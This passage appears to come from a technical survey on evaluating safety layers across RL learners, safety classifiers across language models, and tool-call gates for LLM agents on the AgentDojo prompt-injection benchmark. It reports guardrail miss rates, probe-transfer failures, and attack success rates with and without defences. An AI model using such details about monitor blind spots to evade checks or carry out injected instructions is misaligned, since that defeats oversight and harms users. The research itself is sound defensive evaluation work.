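The interaction is $-5 - (-30) = 25$, meaning that SAC loses 25 points more than PPO. Four averages contribute to its error, each with a variance of $20^2/10 = 40$, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{40 + 40 + 40 + 40} \approx 12.6.$$

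With 40 runs in total, the 95% interval for the difference between the layer's effects on SAC and PPO extends about 2.03 standard errors in each direction, from −0.7 to 50.7, which just includes zero. The layer's average effect on the two learners is −17.5, with a standard error of 6.3 and a 95% interval from −30 to −5. The experiment therefore shows that the layer reduces performance on average, but it does not show whether the layer hurts SAC more than PPO.

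In the table, the layer has a significant effect on SAC and no significant effect on PPO, but the two effects could be the same size. The interval for PPO includes a loss of 23 points, and the interval for SAC includes a loss of 12. The results therefore do not show that the layer harms only SAC.

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect, so estimating the interaction with the same precision takes four times as many runs. If the true interaction is 25, a comparison with ten seeds per combination will detect it only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 20 seeds per combination, or 80 runs for two learners in one environment.

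More learners also mean more comparisons. Five learners make ten pairs, and if an experimenter tests each pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm rises well above 5%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten tests, detecting an interaction of 25 then takes about 34 seeds per combination instead of 20.

The experimenter also has to choose the scale in advance. If a layer reduces one learner's score from 100 to 90 and another's from 20 to 18, the interaction is 8 points on an absolute scale but zero on a percentage scale, because both learners lose 10%.

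Pairing runs can reduce the number a comparison needs. Patterson and colleagues recommend giving both members of a comparison the same random events and analysing the difference within each pair. Using the same seed may not achieve this. If the whole program shares one random number generator, a learner with a larger network draws more numbers at the start, so the environment begins in a different state. A safety layer that picks random replacement actions would cause the same problem. The learner, the layer and the environment therefore each need their own generator.

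Tomilin and colleagues come close to a crossed design for the Lagrangian method. They trained PPO and SAC with and without a multiplier on four tasks, using the same number of steps and comparable learning rates for the multiplier. SAC met the cost limit on all four tasks with the multiplier and on none without it. On a task where a humanoid must walk under a low ceiling, PPO met the limit even without a multiplier. With the multiplier, PPO earned a reward of 2,719 on that task and SAC earned 4,988. PPO earned more than SAC on two other tasks, where SAC's costs were 5.4 and 0.4, far below the limit of 25. Tomilin and colleagues compare the methods' final scores but do not calculate an interaction.

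### Equal tuning

A crossed design is fair only if each combination gets the same amount of tuning. Giving them all the same settings can favor one algorithm. When Henderson and colleagues enlarged the policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300, PPO's return on HalfCheetah fell from 2,201 to −1,180, while DDPG's rose from 4,198 to 5,579. An experimenter who used the larger network for both would conclude that PPO can't do the task.

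Tuning can also reverse a ranking of safety methods. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to push a block past hazards. Lowering one setting, which limits the size of PPO's updates, raised the rewards of three safety methods from 25–34 to about 81. This put them ahead of a method that had ranked above them.

Patterson and colleagues recommend trying the same number of settings for each algorithm. Trying more settings raises the best score even if they are all equally good, because the experimenter keeps the luckiest result. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes most of this bias. *RLDISCOVER* picked the best of many candidate programs for each task, then retested the winners and got slightly lower scores on 7 of 9 tasks.

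The best settings with a safety layer may differ from the best settings without it. If the claim is that a developer can add the layer to a working agent and change nothing else, testers should keep the settings that work best without the layer. If the claim is that every learner can do well with the layer, they should retune each learner with the layer on, though a layer that passes this test could easily fail the first.

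### Showing that learners respond alike

Experimenters often test a layer on several learners, find no significant difference in its effect, and conclude that it works equally well with all of them. Colas and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues both warn against this kind of inference. A non-significant result can mean that there is no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one. In the worked example, the interval for the interaction runs from almost zero to 50 points, which is half of SAC's score, so the layer might lower SAC's score by 50 points more than it lowers PPO's. An experiment with two seeds per learner would almost always find no significant difference, so almost any layer would pass this test.

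An equivalence test treats the learners as different unless the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. The margin is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. In the usual version, the 90% confidence interval for the interaction has to lie entirely within the margin. The experimenter must set the margin before the experiment, because a margin chosen afterwards can be made wide enough to fit almost any result.

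Suppose the margin in the example is 10 points. With ten seeds per combination, the 90% interval extends about 21 points in each direction, so the experiment can't show equivalence whatever the result. Showing equivalence requires at least 44 seeds per combination, even if the measured interaction is exactly zero. If the true interaction is zero, an experiment needs about 137 seeds per combination, or almost 550 runs in total, to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

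That is a lot of runs, but they are feasible on a fast simulator. On one task, a full PPO run took Tomilin and colleagues 13 minutes on a single graphics card, and a SAC run took 41 minutes. At those speeds, all 550 runs would take about ten days, plus whatever time the safety layer adds.

A claim of generality may not require equal effects, either. A layer that improves one learner's performance and leaves another's unchanged is still good for both. The experimenter can instead test whether each learner loses less than 10 points. If the layer has no effect on a learner's performance, about 50 seeds with the layer and 50 without give an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 10 points. If the true loss is 5 points, the test needs about 200 of each, because the loss is closer to the 10-point limit. The claim requires every learner to pass, so the tests need no correction for multiple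 comparisons.

### When no violation occurs

Safety results often consist of a row of zeros. If the true probability of a violation is $p$, then $n$ independent trials all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works well when $n$ is large.

| Result | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
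|---|---|
| No violation in 100 episodes | 3% of episodes |
| No failure in 10 training runs | 26% of training runs |
| No failure with 5 learners | 45% of learners |

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports a bound of this kind for training runs. None of its 50 seeds reached a given outcome, and it put the probability that a new seed would reach it between 0 and 7.1%. The formula above would give an upper limit of 5.8%, because it bounds the rate only from above.

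What counts as a trial matters more than the choice of formula. Suppose ten trained agents each complete 100 episodes without a violation. Treating these as 1,000 independent trials gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the violation rate. But if one training run in ten produces an agent that often breaks the rules, ten runs would include no such agent about 35% of the time, and all 1,000 episodes could then be free of violations. The episodes show that these ten agents are fairly safe, but they are much weaker evidence about the next agent trained with the same method.

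Comparing failure rates takes even more runs. *Memory or a Clock?* calculates that it would take 93 seeds to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of runs that learn a task, and 369 to detect a difference of 5.

The bound for learners is the least reliable. It would hold if the five learners were a random sample of all learning algorithms, but researchers choose popular ones that are already in their software and known to work on similar tasks. Two of the five learners in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark were versions of PPO, and two of Carr and colleagues' five were versions of DQN. Even 45% may therefore be too optimistic for an unfamiliar learner.

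Testing more learners lowers the bound only slowly, since it would take 59 randomly chosen ones without a failure to bring it down to 5%. It is better to choose learners that differ in ways that might cause a failure, such as whether they update from the proposed or the executed action. Patterson and colleagues argue that insights about why an algorithm behaves as it does tend to generalize better than rankings. Where the induction proof applies, experiments only need to check its premises and how well each learner performs.

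### What to report

For every learner in every environment, a paper should give the results with and without the layer, the interval for the difference, and the number of seeds. An average over learners can hide one that fails. The paper should also state how many settings the experimenters tried for each combination and whether the reported runs used new seeds. The results should include runs that crashed or never learned. They should also explain what the error bars show, because a bar of one standard error contains the true average only about two times in three.

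The scoring rule alone can change which algorithm ranks higher. Agarwal and colleagues found that one Atari learner had seemed better than another because its reported score was the highest reached during training instead of the final one. When both were scored the same way, the order reversed. Kasaura and colleagues used the best checkpoint, so their results also call for caution.

Papers that make safety claims also need to report the worst run. With a small number of seeds, a paper can list every run. With more, Patterson and colleagues suggest a tolerance interval, a range that contains a stated share of all possible runs, such as 90%, with a stated confidence. Unlike a confidence interval for the average, a tolerance interval doesn't shrink towards zero width as runs are added, because the runs themselves still differ. Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, 46 runs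 are needed for the range from the worst to the best to contain at least 90% of all possible runs with 95% confidence. With ten runs, the confidence is only about 26%.

Violations during training need to be measured separately from those of the finished policy. Tomilin and colleagues take the amount by which a method's cost exceeds the limit, average it over training, and divide it by the limit, so 0.5 means the cost exceeded the limit by 50% on average. On a task where a humanoid has to keep below a speed limit, three of the four constraint methods they examined for this exceeded the cost limit during training, although all four met it at the end. One of the three, P3O, learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, but had the most violations during training on all but one task. On the humanoid task, its average excess was larger than the limit. This measure misses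 violations whose total cost stays within the limit, so a policy with a steady cost of 20 per episode scores zero when the limit is 25.

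## Classifiers that screen text from different language models

An output guardrail controls whether a language model's text reaches the user, roughly as a shield controls whether a learner's action is carried out. The claim to test is therefore that one guardrail works equally well with different base models. Most such guardrails are classifiers, usually smaller language models trained or prompted to label text as safe or unsafe. An input guardrail labels the user's request in the same way.

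The analogy is weakest for training. Developers usually finish training a base model before anyone attaches a guardrail to it, so the model doesn't adapt to the guardrail. This rules out much of what went wrong with PPO, SAC and TD3, because there is no learning tuple to fill in and the model can't learn to plan around an override. These problems could return if a developer trained the base model further with the guardrail's verdicts as part of the reward. Users can also adapt by rewording a harmful request until one version gets through.

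A text classifier also has no proof of correctness, so the induction argument for shields doesn't apply to it. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 guardrails on the same 79,331 texts, all treated as user prompts. Recall, the share of harmful texts that a guardrail flags, ranged from 16% to 84%. Qwen Guard had the highest recall, but it has a third label for controversial texts, which Harsh and colleagues counted as unsafe. Counting those texts as safe would cut its recall to 47% and move it from first place to tenth.

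As with any filter learned from data, the error rate depends on what the filter has to judge. Let $g$ be the guardrail, $x$ a request and $y$ the response that base model $M$ writes. The guardrail's miss rate with that model is

$$\text{miss}(g, M) = \Pr_{y \sim M(x)}\big[\,g(x,y) = \text{safe} \mid y \text{ is harmful}\,\big].$$

In the same benchmark, Llama Guard missed 19% of the violent texts and 80% of the threats. If those rates also held for responses, and four-fifths of a base model's harmful output were violent and the rest were threats, Llama Guard would miss about 31% of it. The same guardrail would miss about 67% if the proportions were reversed.

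Base models also differ in how much harmful text they write. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, gave six models the same 1,000 prompts and labelled the answers with Llama Guard 3, which flagged 2.0% of the answers from Qwen2.5-3B and 12.2% of those from Mistral-7B. A guardrail that missed a fifth of the harmful answers from each would let through about 4 per 1,000 from Qwen and 24 per 1,000 from Mistral. To tell whether a guardrail suits one model better than another, researchers therefore need to compare its miss rate on each model rather than the number of harmful answers that reach users.

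### Five guardrails and eight response writers

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a crossed design, in which every guardrail judges responses from every base model. The paper studies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. It tests whether harmless documents change a guardrail's judgment when the guardrail also receives them.

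The researchers collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven existing datasets and added five Wikipedia passages to each. Eight language models, all versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma or GPT-oss, then answered the expanded queries, except those too long for a given model, producing 54,179 responses. Five guardrails judged each response twice, once with only the original query and once with the query and the passages. Three of the guardrails were versions of Llama Guard. The other two were GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, general-purpose models from OpenAI that received the same instructions as Llama Guard.

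The response is identical both times, and the passages are harmless, so the judgment should stay the same. If $x_{\text{RAG}}$ is the query with its passages and $D$ is the set of query-response pairs, the flip rate is the share of judgments that change:

$$\text{FR}(g) = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D : g(x,y) \neq g(x_{\text{RAG}},y)\}|}{|D|}.$$

The passages changed an average of 8.4% of the judgments of responses, with a range of 5% to 15% across guardrails. When the guardrails screened the queries alone, the average was 10.9%. Llama Guard 4 changed 24% of its judgments of queries, the most of the five guardrails, but it changed the smallest share of its judgments of responses among the three Llama Guards.

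Splitting the responses by the model that wrote them gives the result most relevant to generality. Responses from Gemma-7B had the lowest flip rate of the eight models when Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 judged them, but the highest when GPT-oss-20B did. So which base model's text is easiest to judge consistently depends on the guardrail. She and colleagues leave the cause open.

Chance is unlikely to explain a difference of several percentage points. Each model wrote almost 6,800 responses, so if the queries are independent, the 95% interval for a flip rate near 8% extends about 0.7 percentage points in each direction. But eight models from four families are a small sample of base models, and several are closely related.

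### When a changed judgment is a wrong one

The passages may lead a guardrail to flip from a wrong judgment to a right one, and a guardrail that labelled everything safe would have a flip rate of zero. She and colleagues therefore distinguish between negative flips, where a right judgment becomes wrong, and positive flips, where a wrong judgment becomes right.

For the queries this was easy, because all of them were harmful. On average, 72% of the flips were negative, and the share of harmful queries that the guardrails missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. With 1,569 harmless queries, only 33% of the flips were negative. The encyclopedia text seems to push the guardrails towards the label "safe", which helps with harmless queries and hurts with harmful ones.

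The responses had no labels, so the researchers checked 150 flips by hand, 30 for each guardrail. Of these, 64% were negative, but the guardrails differed:

| Guardrail | Negative flips out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 17 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 24 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 22 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 23 |

GPT-oss-20B changed about 15% of its judgments. If 73% of those changes were for the worse and 27% for the better, the passages lowered its accuracy by roughly 7 percentage points. Most of Llama Guard 3's changes in the sample were improvements, but with 30 changes, the true share for the worse could be anywhere from about 19% to 51%.

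The sample is too small to explain what happened with Gemma-7B. Thirty flips across eight response writers is only about four for each pairing of guardrail and model. When GPT-oss-20B receives the passages, it may make more errors on Gemma's responses, or it may correct more errors. Finding out which base models a guardrail suits would require labeling a few hundred responses from each model and comparing the miss and false-alarm rates.

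The instability is hard to remove. A single retrieved passage changed 12.4% of GPT-oss-20B's judgments of responses. Instructions to ignore retrieved passages lowered the flip rate for all five output guardrails, but only modestly. Setting GPT-oss-120B to reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 1.5 percentage points. If the software keeps the user's question separate from the passages, a developer can leave the passages out of the guardrail's input, but that doesn't address differences between the base models' own writing.

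### Three things called transfer

Papers on guardrails use "transfer" and "model-agnostic" for at least three different things:

- Screening a new model's text: the guardrail stays exactly as it was, and a different base model writes what it judges.
- Rebuilding the guardrail: developers reuse the training data but start from a different backbone, the language model that they train into a guardrail.
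- Moving a probe: a small classifier that takes the internal activations of one base model as its input is applied to another base model.

A guardrail that takes only text as input can screen responses from any base model, though perhaps not equally well. A rebuilt guardrail may do well on the usual tests even if no one has tried it on a new base model's output. A probe can fail to transfer between two models even if a text classifier works on text from both.

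### The model that wrote the training responses

A guardrail might suit some base models better than others partly because a language model wrote the responses it was trained on. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. Their guardrail screens text about finance, medicine and law, where technical terms can hide a harmful request. It was trained partly on harmful answers from an early version of Mistral-7B, which they chose because it complied with harmful requests more readily than newer models.

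They then replaced these answers with ones from a stronger model, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, kept the proportions of safe and unsafe answers the same, and trained the guardrail again. They measured both versions by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

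| Test of response screening | F1, trained on answers from the 7B model | F1, trained on answers from the 24B model |
|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard's own test | 92.7 | 94.5 |
| Average of five public benchmarks | 78.5 | 74.3 |
| Aegis 2.0, one of the five | 82.7 | 70.5 |
| SafeRLHF, one of the five | 64.1 | 64.1 |

The loss on the public benchmarks is more certain than the gain on ExpGuard's own test. Over three training runs of the original guardrail that differed only in seed, the public average had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so a drop of 4.2 is far outside the usual variation. More than half of the drop came from Aegis 2.0. On ExpGuard's test the standard deviation was 1.0, so the gain of 1.8 could partly be luck.

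Choi and colleagues suggest that older or smaller models wrote the responses in many public benchmarks, and that the 7B model writes more like them. If so, a guardrail partly learns what harmful text from a particular generation of models looks like, and it could get worse as base models improve. This explanation may be incomplete. The responses in ExpGuard's own test seem to come from the same process as the original training data, and there the guardrail trained on the stronger model's answers did slightly better. A cleaner experiment would train a separate guardrail on each of several models' responses, then test every guardrail on responses from all of those models.

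### Rebuilding a guardrail on another backbone

Choi and colleagues also trained three different backbones on the same data. The overall averages were almost equal, at 87.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, 87.3 for Llama-3.1-8B and 87.2 for Mistral-7B, and they conclude that the data produces strong classifiers whatever the backbone. But on ExpGuard's own test, the ranking depended on the task. Mistral was best at screening prompts (95.6) and Qwen was worst (93.3). For responses the order was reversed, with Qwen at 92.7 and Mistral at 89.1, so the choice of backbone matters for someone who needs only an output guardrail.

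Reusing the data is harder for a guardrail that has to act while the base model is still writing. Earlier training data for such guardrails marks the exact token, or piece of text, at which a response becomes unsafe. Different models split text into tokens differently, so a mark at the 37th token for one model may fall in the middle of a token for another.

StreamGuard avoids the problem by attaching its labels to stretches of text. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, took the opening part of a response, had four language models continue it four times each, and scored every completed response with an existing guardrail. The training target is the average score,

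$$\hat v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{m=1}^{16} O(x,\, y_{\text{start}} + c_m),$$

where $y_{\text{start}}$ is the opening, $c_m$ is one of the continuations and $O$ is the existing guardrail's score between 0 and 1. If 12 continuations score 1 and four score 0, the target is 0.75. A new backbone can learn from the same openings and targets however it splits the text into tokens.

StreamGuard's main version uses Llama 3 as its backbone. A version built on Gemma3-1B had an average F1 of 81.3 on responses, slightly above the 80.2 of the Llama version of the same size. It missed 3.5% of 813 unsafe responses, compared with 5.5% for the Llama version.

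The paper also reports an F1 of 98.2 for the Gemma version on those 813 responses. Every response in that set is unsafe, so false alarms are impossible and precision is always 100%. The F1 score therefore adds no information beyond the 3.5% miss rate, and a guardrail that flagged everything would score 100.

These results show that the training data can be reused, which saves a developer a lot of computing. The rebuilt guardrails still depend on particular language models, because Llama and Qwen models wrote the continuations and Qwen3Guard scored them. If Qwen3Guard tends to miss a kind of harm, the training targets for that harm will be low whichever backbone is used. The experiments also don't compare how well a finished StreamGuard screens output from different base models.

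### Why a probe does not fit a second model

A probe is a small classifier that takes its input from inside the base model. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe, often just a weighted sum of these numbers, estimates something such as whether the answer is harmful. It takes little extra computation because the base model computes the activations anyway. But a probe trained on one base model normally can't be used on another.

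Layers in different models can differ in size. In the six models that Bakker and Louizos used for safety monitoring, a layer produces between 2,048 and 4,096 numbers. Even when the sizes match, the 500th number in one model need not mean the same thing as the 500th number in another.

In a toy example, each model represents a text with two numbers. In model A, a typical harmful text has the activations $(1, 0)$ and a typical harmless one has $(0, 1)$. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gives 1 for the harmful text and −1 for the harmless one. Model B has the same activations rotated by 90 degrees, so the harmful text is at $(0, 1)$ and the harmless one at $(-1, 0)$. The same probe gives −1 for both, so it can't tell them apart.

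Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are a real case of this kind, since they have the same number of layers and activations per layer. Ordinary probes moved from one model to the other had an average AUROC of 49.7%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50%.

### Distances to shared examples

The remedy is to describe each text by how far it is from a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, instead of by its activations. In the toy example, the two typical texts can serve as the anchors. In model A, a new text might be 20 degrees from the harmful anchor and 70 degrees from the harmless one. Rotating all the activations doesn't change the angles between them, so the text is at the same angles from the anchors in model B. A probe that takes these angles as input therefore works on both models.

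Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers of a model into one long vector $h(x)$ for each text $x$. With anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$, the new coordinates of the text are

$$R(x) = \big[\,s(h(x), h(a_1)),\ \dots,\ s(h(x), h(a_k))\,\big], \qquad s(u,v) = \arccos\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The function $s$ is the angle between two vectors, so every base model, whatever its size, produces exactly $k$ numbers per text. The first number always corresponds to the first anchor. Because all the layers are used, nobody has to match individual layers of one model to those of another.

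To move a probe to a new model, a developer runs the anchors through that model once, without labels, and then applies the old probe unchanged. Real models differ by more than a rotation, so only experiments can show whether this works.

Some independent evidence suggests that models arrange texts in similar ways. In one test, a matching program received only the distances between the 600 anchors in each of two models, with their order scrambled. It paired 20.7% of the anchors correctly, compared with 0.16% for random pairing.

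### How much accuracy survives the move

For the safety tests, Bakker and Louizos took 1,000 prompts from each of two datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and had all six models answer them. Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers, and the probes learned to predict its labels, so the results measure agreement with another guardrail, including its mistakes. In each dataset, Bakker and Louizos used 600 prompts as both training data and anchors, and 200 for testing.

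They compared four arrangements. In two, the probe runs on the model it was trained on and takes either the ordinary activations or the anchor coordinates as input. Naive transfer applies probes from each of the other five models to the new one and averages the results. Calibrated transfer tests each of those five probes on the other four models, which already have labels, and uses the one with the best average. Neither kind of transfer uses labels from the new model.

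| Measure | Same model, ordinary probe | Same model, anchored probe | Naive transfer | Calibrated transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, BeaverTails | 96.5 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 86.4 |
| AUROC, Toxic-chat | 88.6 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| Recall at 10% false alarms, BeaverTails | 86.0 | 82.0 | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| Recall at 10% false alarms, Toxic-chat | 68.6 | 65.9 | 47.7 | 53.0 |

Changing to anchor coordinates reduces performance only slightly by itself. Moving the probe to another model reduces it more, by an amount that depends on the measure. By AUROC, calibrated transfer keeps 81% of the anchored probe's advantage over guessing on BeaverTails and 90% on Toxic-chat. The paper's headline claim is based on the average of the two, 85%.

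AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would block half of all harmless answers, but a developer has to choose one and usually wants few false alarms. At a threshold that flags 10% of harmless answers, the probe misses 18% of harmful BeaverTails answers on its own model and 36.5% after calibrated transfer.

Even a 10% false positive rate produces many false alarms. If 500 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the transferred probe would catch about 318 of them and also flag 950 harmless ones, so about three out of four alarms would be false.

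The figures for calibrated transfer are also uncertain. The recall of 63.5% has a standard error of 10.5 points over three seeds, so its lead over naive transfer on BeaverTails could be due to chance. Only about 2% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers to the BeaverTails prompts were harmful, or around four in a test set of 200.

### Where the transferred probe fails

The averages include some complete failures. Between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, anchored probes did well in three of four tests, with AUROCs from 82% to 90%. But the probe trained on Mistral's BeaverTails answers reached only 42.9% on Llama, which is worse than guessing. Probes trained on Mistral also did poorly on most other models in that dataset, although probes trained on other models worked well on Mistral. The direction of transfer therefore mattered more than whether the two models were similar in size.

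Bakker and Louizos then tried three models from families they had not used to choose the probe. This table compares the transferred probe's AUROC with that of an anchored probe trained on each new model.

| New model | Toxic-chat, own probe | Toxic-chat, transferred | BeaverTails, own probe | BeaverTails, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 89.6 | 87.6 | 95.1 | 79.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 86.9 | 72.6 | 85.6 | 63.0 |
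| GPT-oss-20B | 73.1 | 66.9 | 85.2 | 57.5 |

On Toxic-chat, OLMo lost almost nothing and Gemma lost 14 points, though with a standard error of 11. The BeaverTails results are weaker evidence because only 1% to 5% of these models' answers were harmful, and one of the three OLMo test sets contained no harmful answers.

A separate experiment on mathematics shows that a probe can fail on a new model even if the model's activations contain the information it needs, because the information is arranged in a way that the probe's weights don't fit. The probes predicted from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether the final answer would be correct. Calibrated transfer between four models reached 78.0%, close to the 81.8% for probes used on the model they were trained on. On GPT-oss-20B, the transferred probe reached only 52.4%, while a new probe trained on that model reached about 78.5%.

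Probes did worse when the kind of conversation changed along with the model. A probe trained on BeaverTails and moved to another model's Toxic-chat answers reached 65.1% after calibration, and one trained on Toxic-chat and moved to another model's BeaverTails answers reached 79.6%. The change of model explains only part of the drop, since anchored probes that stayed on the same model scored 70.2% and 85.5%.

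Developers would most like a warning that a probe is about to fail on a new model. Bakker and Louizos checked whether transfer worked better between models that place the anchors at similar distances from one another. The correlation between this similarity and AUROC was only 0.15, and none of their other similarity measures was reliable either. Developers can move a probe without labelling any of the new model's answers, but they need labelled answers to test whether it still works. If 2% of that model's answers are harmful, collecting 50 harmful ones for a test means labelling about 2,500 answers.

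## Tool-call rules applied to agents built on different models

A text classifier checks what a language model writes, but many models now also take actions. A language-model agent is a program in which a base model works on a task by making tool calls, which are structured requests such as "send this email" or "transfer this sum to that account". The surrounding software carries out each call and adds the result to the model's input, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer.

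Some of the text an agent reads was written by outsiders, such as web pages, emails or shared files. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in this text, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. One kind of guardrail checks the agent's tool calls and blocks any that break a rule, whatever text led the model to propose them.

### What AgentDojo measures

Most tests of such rules use AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024 that simulates a bank, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel-booking service and an office with email and files. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, used a version with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, each of which pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. The benchmark has three main measures:

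- Benign utility: the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack: the share of attack cases in which the agent still completes the user's task.
- Attack success rate: the share of attack cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

An agent that refused to make any tool call would have an attack success rate near zero but be almost useless, so the rate means little without the utility figures. Rates from different papers are also hard to compare, because the papers use different base models and some use a version of the benchmark with 949 attack cases.

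### Blocking a call whichever model proposes it

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) let an agent in AgentDojo's bank send money only to accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history. The software that enforces this rule, called a gate, gets its facts from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's claims.

Suppose the user has named account A, and accounts B and C appear in the history. The gate allows payments to A, B and C and blocks a payment to D, whichever model proposes it, for the same reason that a correct shield protects any learner. But the gate guarantees only that the agent follows the rule, so harm is still possible. For example, the gate allows a payment to B that the user never asked for. It also blocks a legitimate payment if the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only in the bill.

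Because the gate's decision doesn't depend on the model, a tester can leave the model's judgment out of the test. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, inserted the harmful call directly into the agent's run, as if the model had already given in. Muruaga's rules limit combinations of calls, because an agent allowed both to read confidential files and to send outside email can leak data. Data theft on AgentDojo fell from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four simulated workplaces. Destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of calls contains a prohibited combination, but the proof covers only the combinations that someone has listed.

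A test like this shows which calls the rules miss, but not how often a real agent will make them, which may vary between models.

### Changing the agent and the judge separately

Nobody can list in advance every call a user might want, so Hempel and colleagues' system, Kairos, refuses, releases or defers each action. It refuses an action that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an action if the values that control it, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source and the data is allowed to go to its destination. It defers everything else, holding the action back where possible while the agent continues working on a temporary copy of its files. A judge, normally a second language model, later decides whether to release the deferred action.

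The judge mainly protects utility. When Hempel and colleagues removed it and refused every deferred action, benign utility with GPT-4.1 as the agent fell from 85.1% to 42.7%, while attack success hardly changed.

Another test varied the agent and the judge independently, using three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model. It ran each agent-judge pairing once on AgentDojo's banking suite, with 16 user tasks and 144 attack cases. Each table cell gives the attack success rate, then benign utility. Model sizes are in billions of parameters. The 35B model uses only 3 billion at a time, so it isn't necessarily the strongest.

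| Agent | No defence | 35B judge | 27B judge | 9B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B | 22.9% / 81.2% | 1.4% / 87.5% | 0.0% / 87.5% | 1.4% / 93.8% |
| 27B | 53.5% / 87.5% | 0.7% / 93.8% | 0.7% / 93.8% | 0.7% / 81.2% |
| 9B | 37.5% / 81.2% | 2.1% / 81.2% | 0.0% / 81.2% | 0.0% / 68.8% |

Without a defence, attack success rates differed by about 30 percentage points across the three agents. With Kairos, no pairing allowed more than three successful attacks out of 144.

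The results for utility are much less certain, because each of the 16 tasks is worth 6.25 points. When the 9B judge replaced the 27B one, the two smaller agents each completed two fewer tasks and the 35B agent completed one more. Hempel and colleagues conclude that a mid-sized judge is good enough, and that the weakest agent scores lowest with any judge. Both conclusions are plausible, but they rest on a few tasks and one family of models.

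A broader test used all of AgentDojo and three unrelated agents, with GPT-4.1 as the judge throughout. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 47.0% of cases against GPT-4.1, 32.3% against Llama-3.3-70B and 28.3% against Qwen3.6-35B. Kairos lowered these rates to 2.7%, 2.4% and 1.3% respectively. Benign utility changed by at most 2.5 points. These attacks were fixed in advance, but in a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, attacks adapted to Kairos succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% for an agent with no defence.

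The experiments test Kairos's decisions, but not how well it isolates the agent. In real use, the agent runs in a virtual machine, and everything it does to outside files or the network has to pass through Kairos. AgentDojo's tools exist only in the benchmark's memory, so Hempel and colleagues connected Kairos to them with an adapter.

### Reported and executed attacks

Yu and colleagues' gate uses no language model while the agent works. Beforehand, a language model turns a written policy into candidate rules, and ordinary software repairs or rejects the ones that can't function. The finished rules don't change with the agent, so the same rules can be applied to agents built on two different models.

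In AgentDojo's banking environment, attack success fell from 46.5% to zero with Gemma-4-26B and from 44.1% to zero with Llama-3.3-70B. Both agents still tried to make the attacker's call in about 40% of cases, and the gate blocked every attempt. Without this count of attempts, the zeros could mean that the models had ignored the attacks.

The models seemed to differ in the other three workplaces. In this table, the reported rate is the share of attacks that AgentDojo scored as successful. The executed rate counts a reported attack only if a harmful call that changed something took effect.

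| Workplace | Gemma, no gate | Gemma with gate: reported / executed | Llama, no gate | Llama with gate: reported / executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 46.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 44.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 59.0% | 10.5% / 0.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% / 0.7% | 60.7% | 5.7% / 1.4% |
| Office | 7.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.4% / 0.0% |

On Slack, the gate blocked every harmful call in all 11 cases that AgentDojo reported as successful attacks on Llama. AgentDojo counted them as successes because it scores the attack's goal in these cases by the calls an agent issues, even if they have no effect. Llama continued through the whole sequence of calls after each refusal and Gemma didn't, so the models differed in persistence and not in the harm they did. On the travel service, most of the reported attacks had a goal that the agent could meet in its written answer, so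 the gate had no tool call to check.

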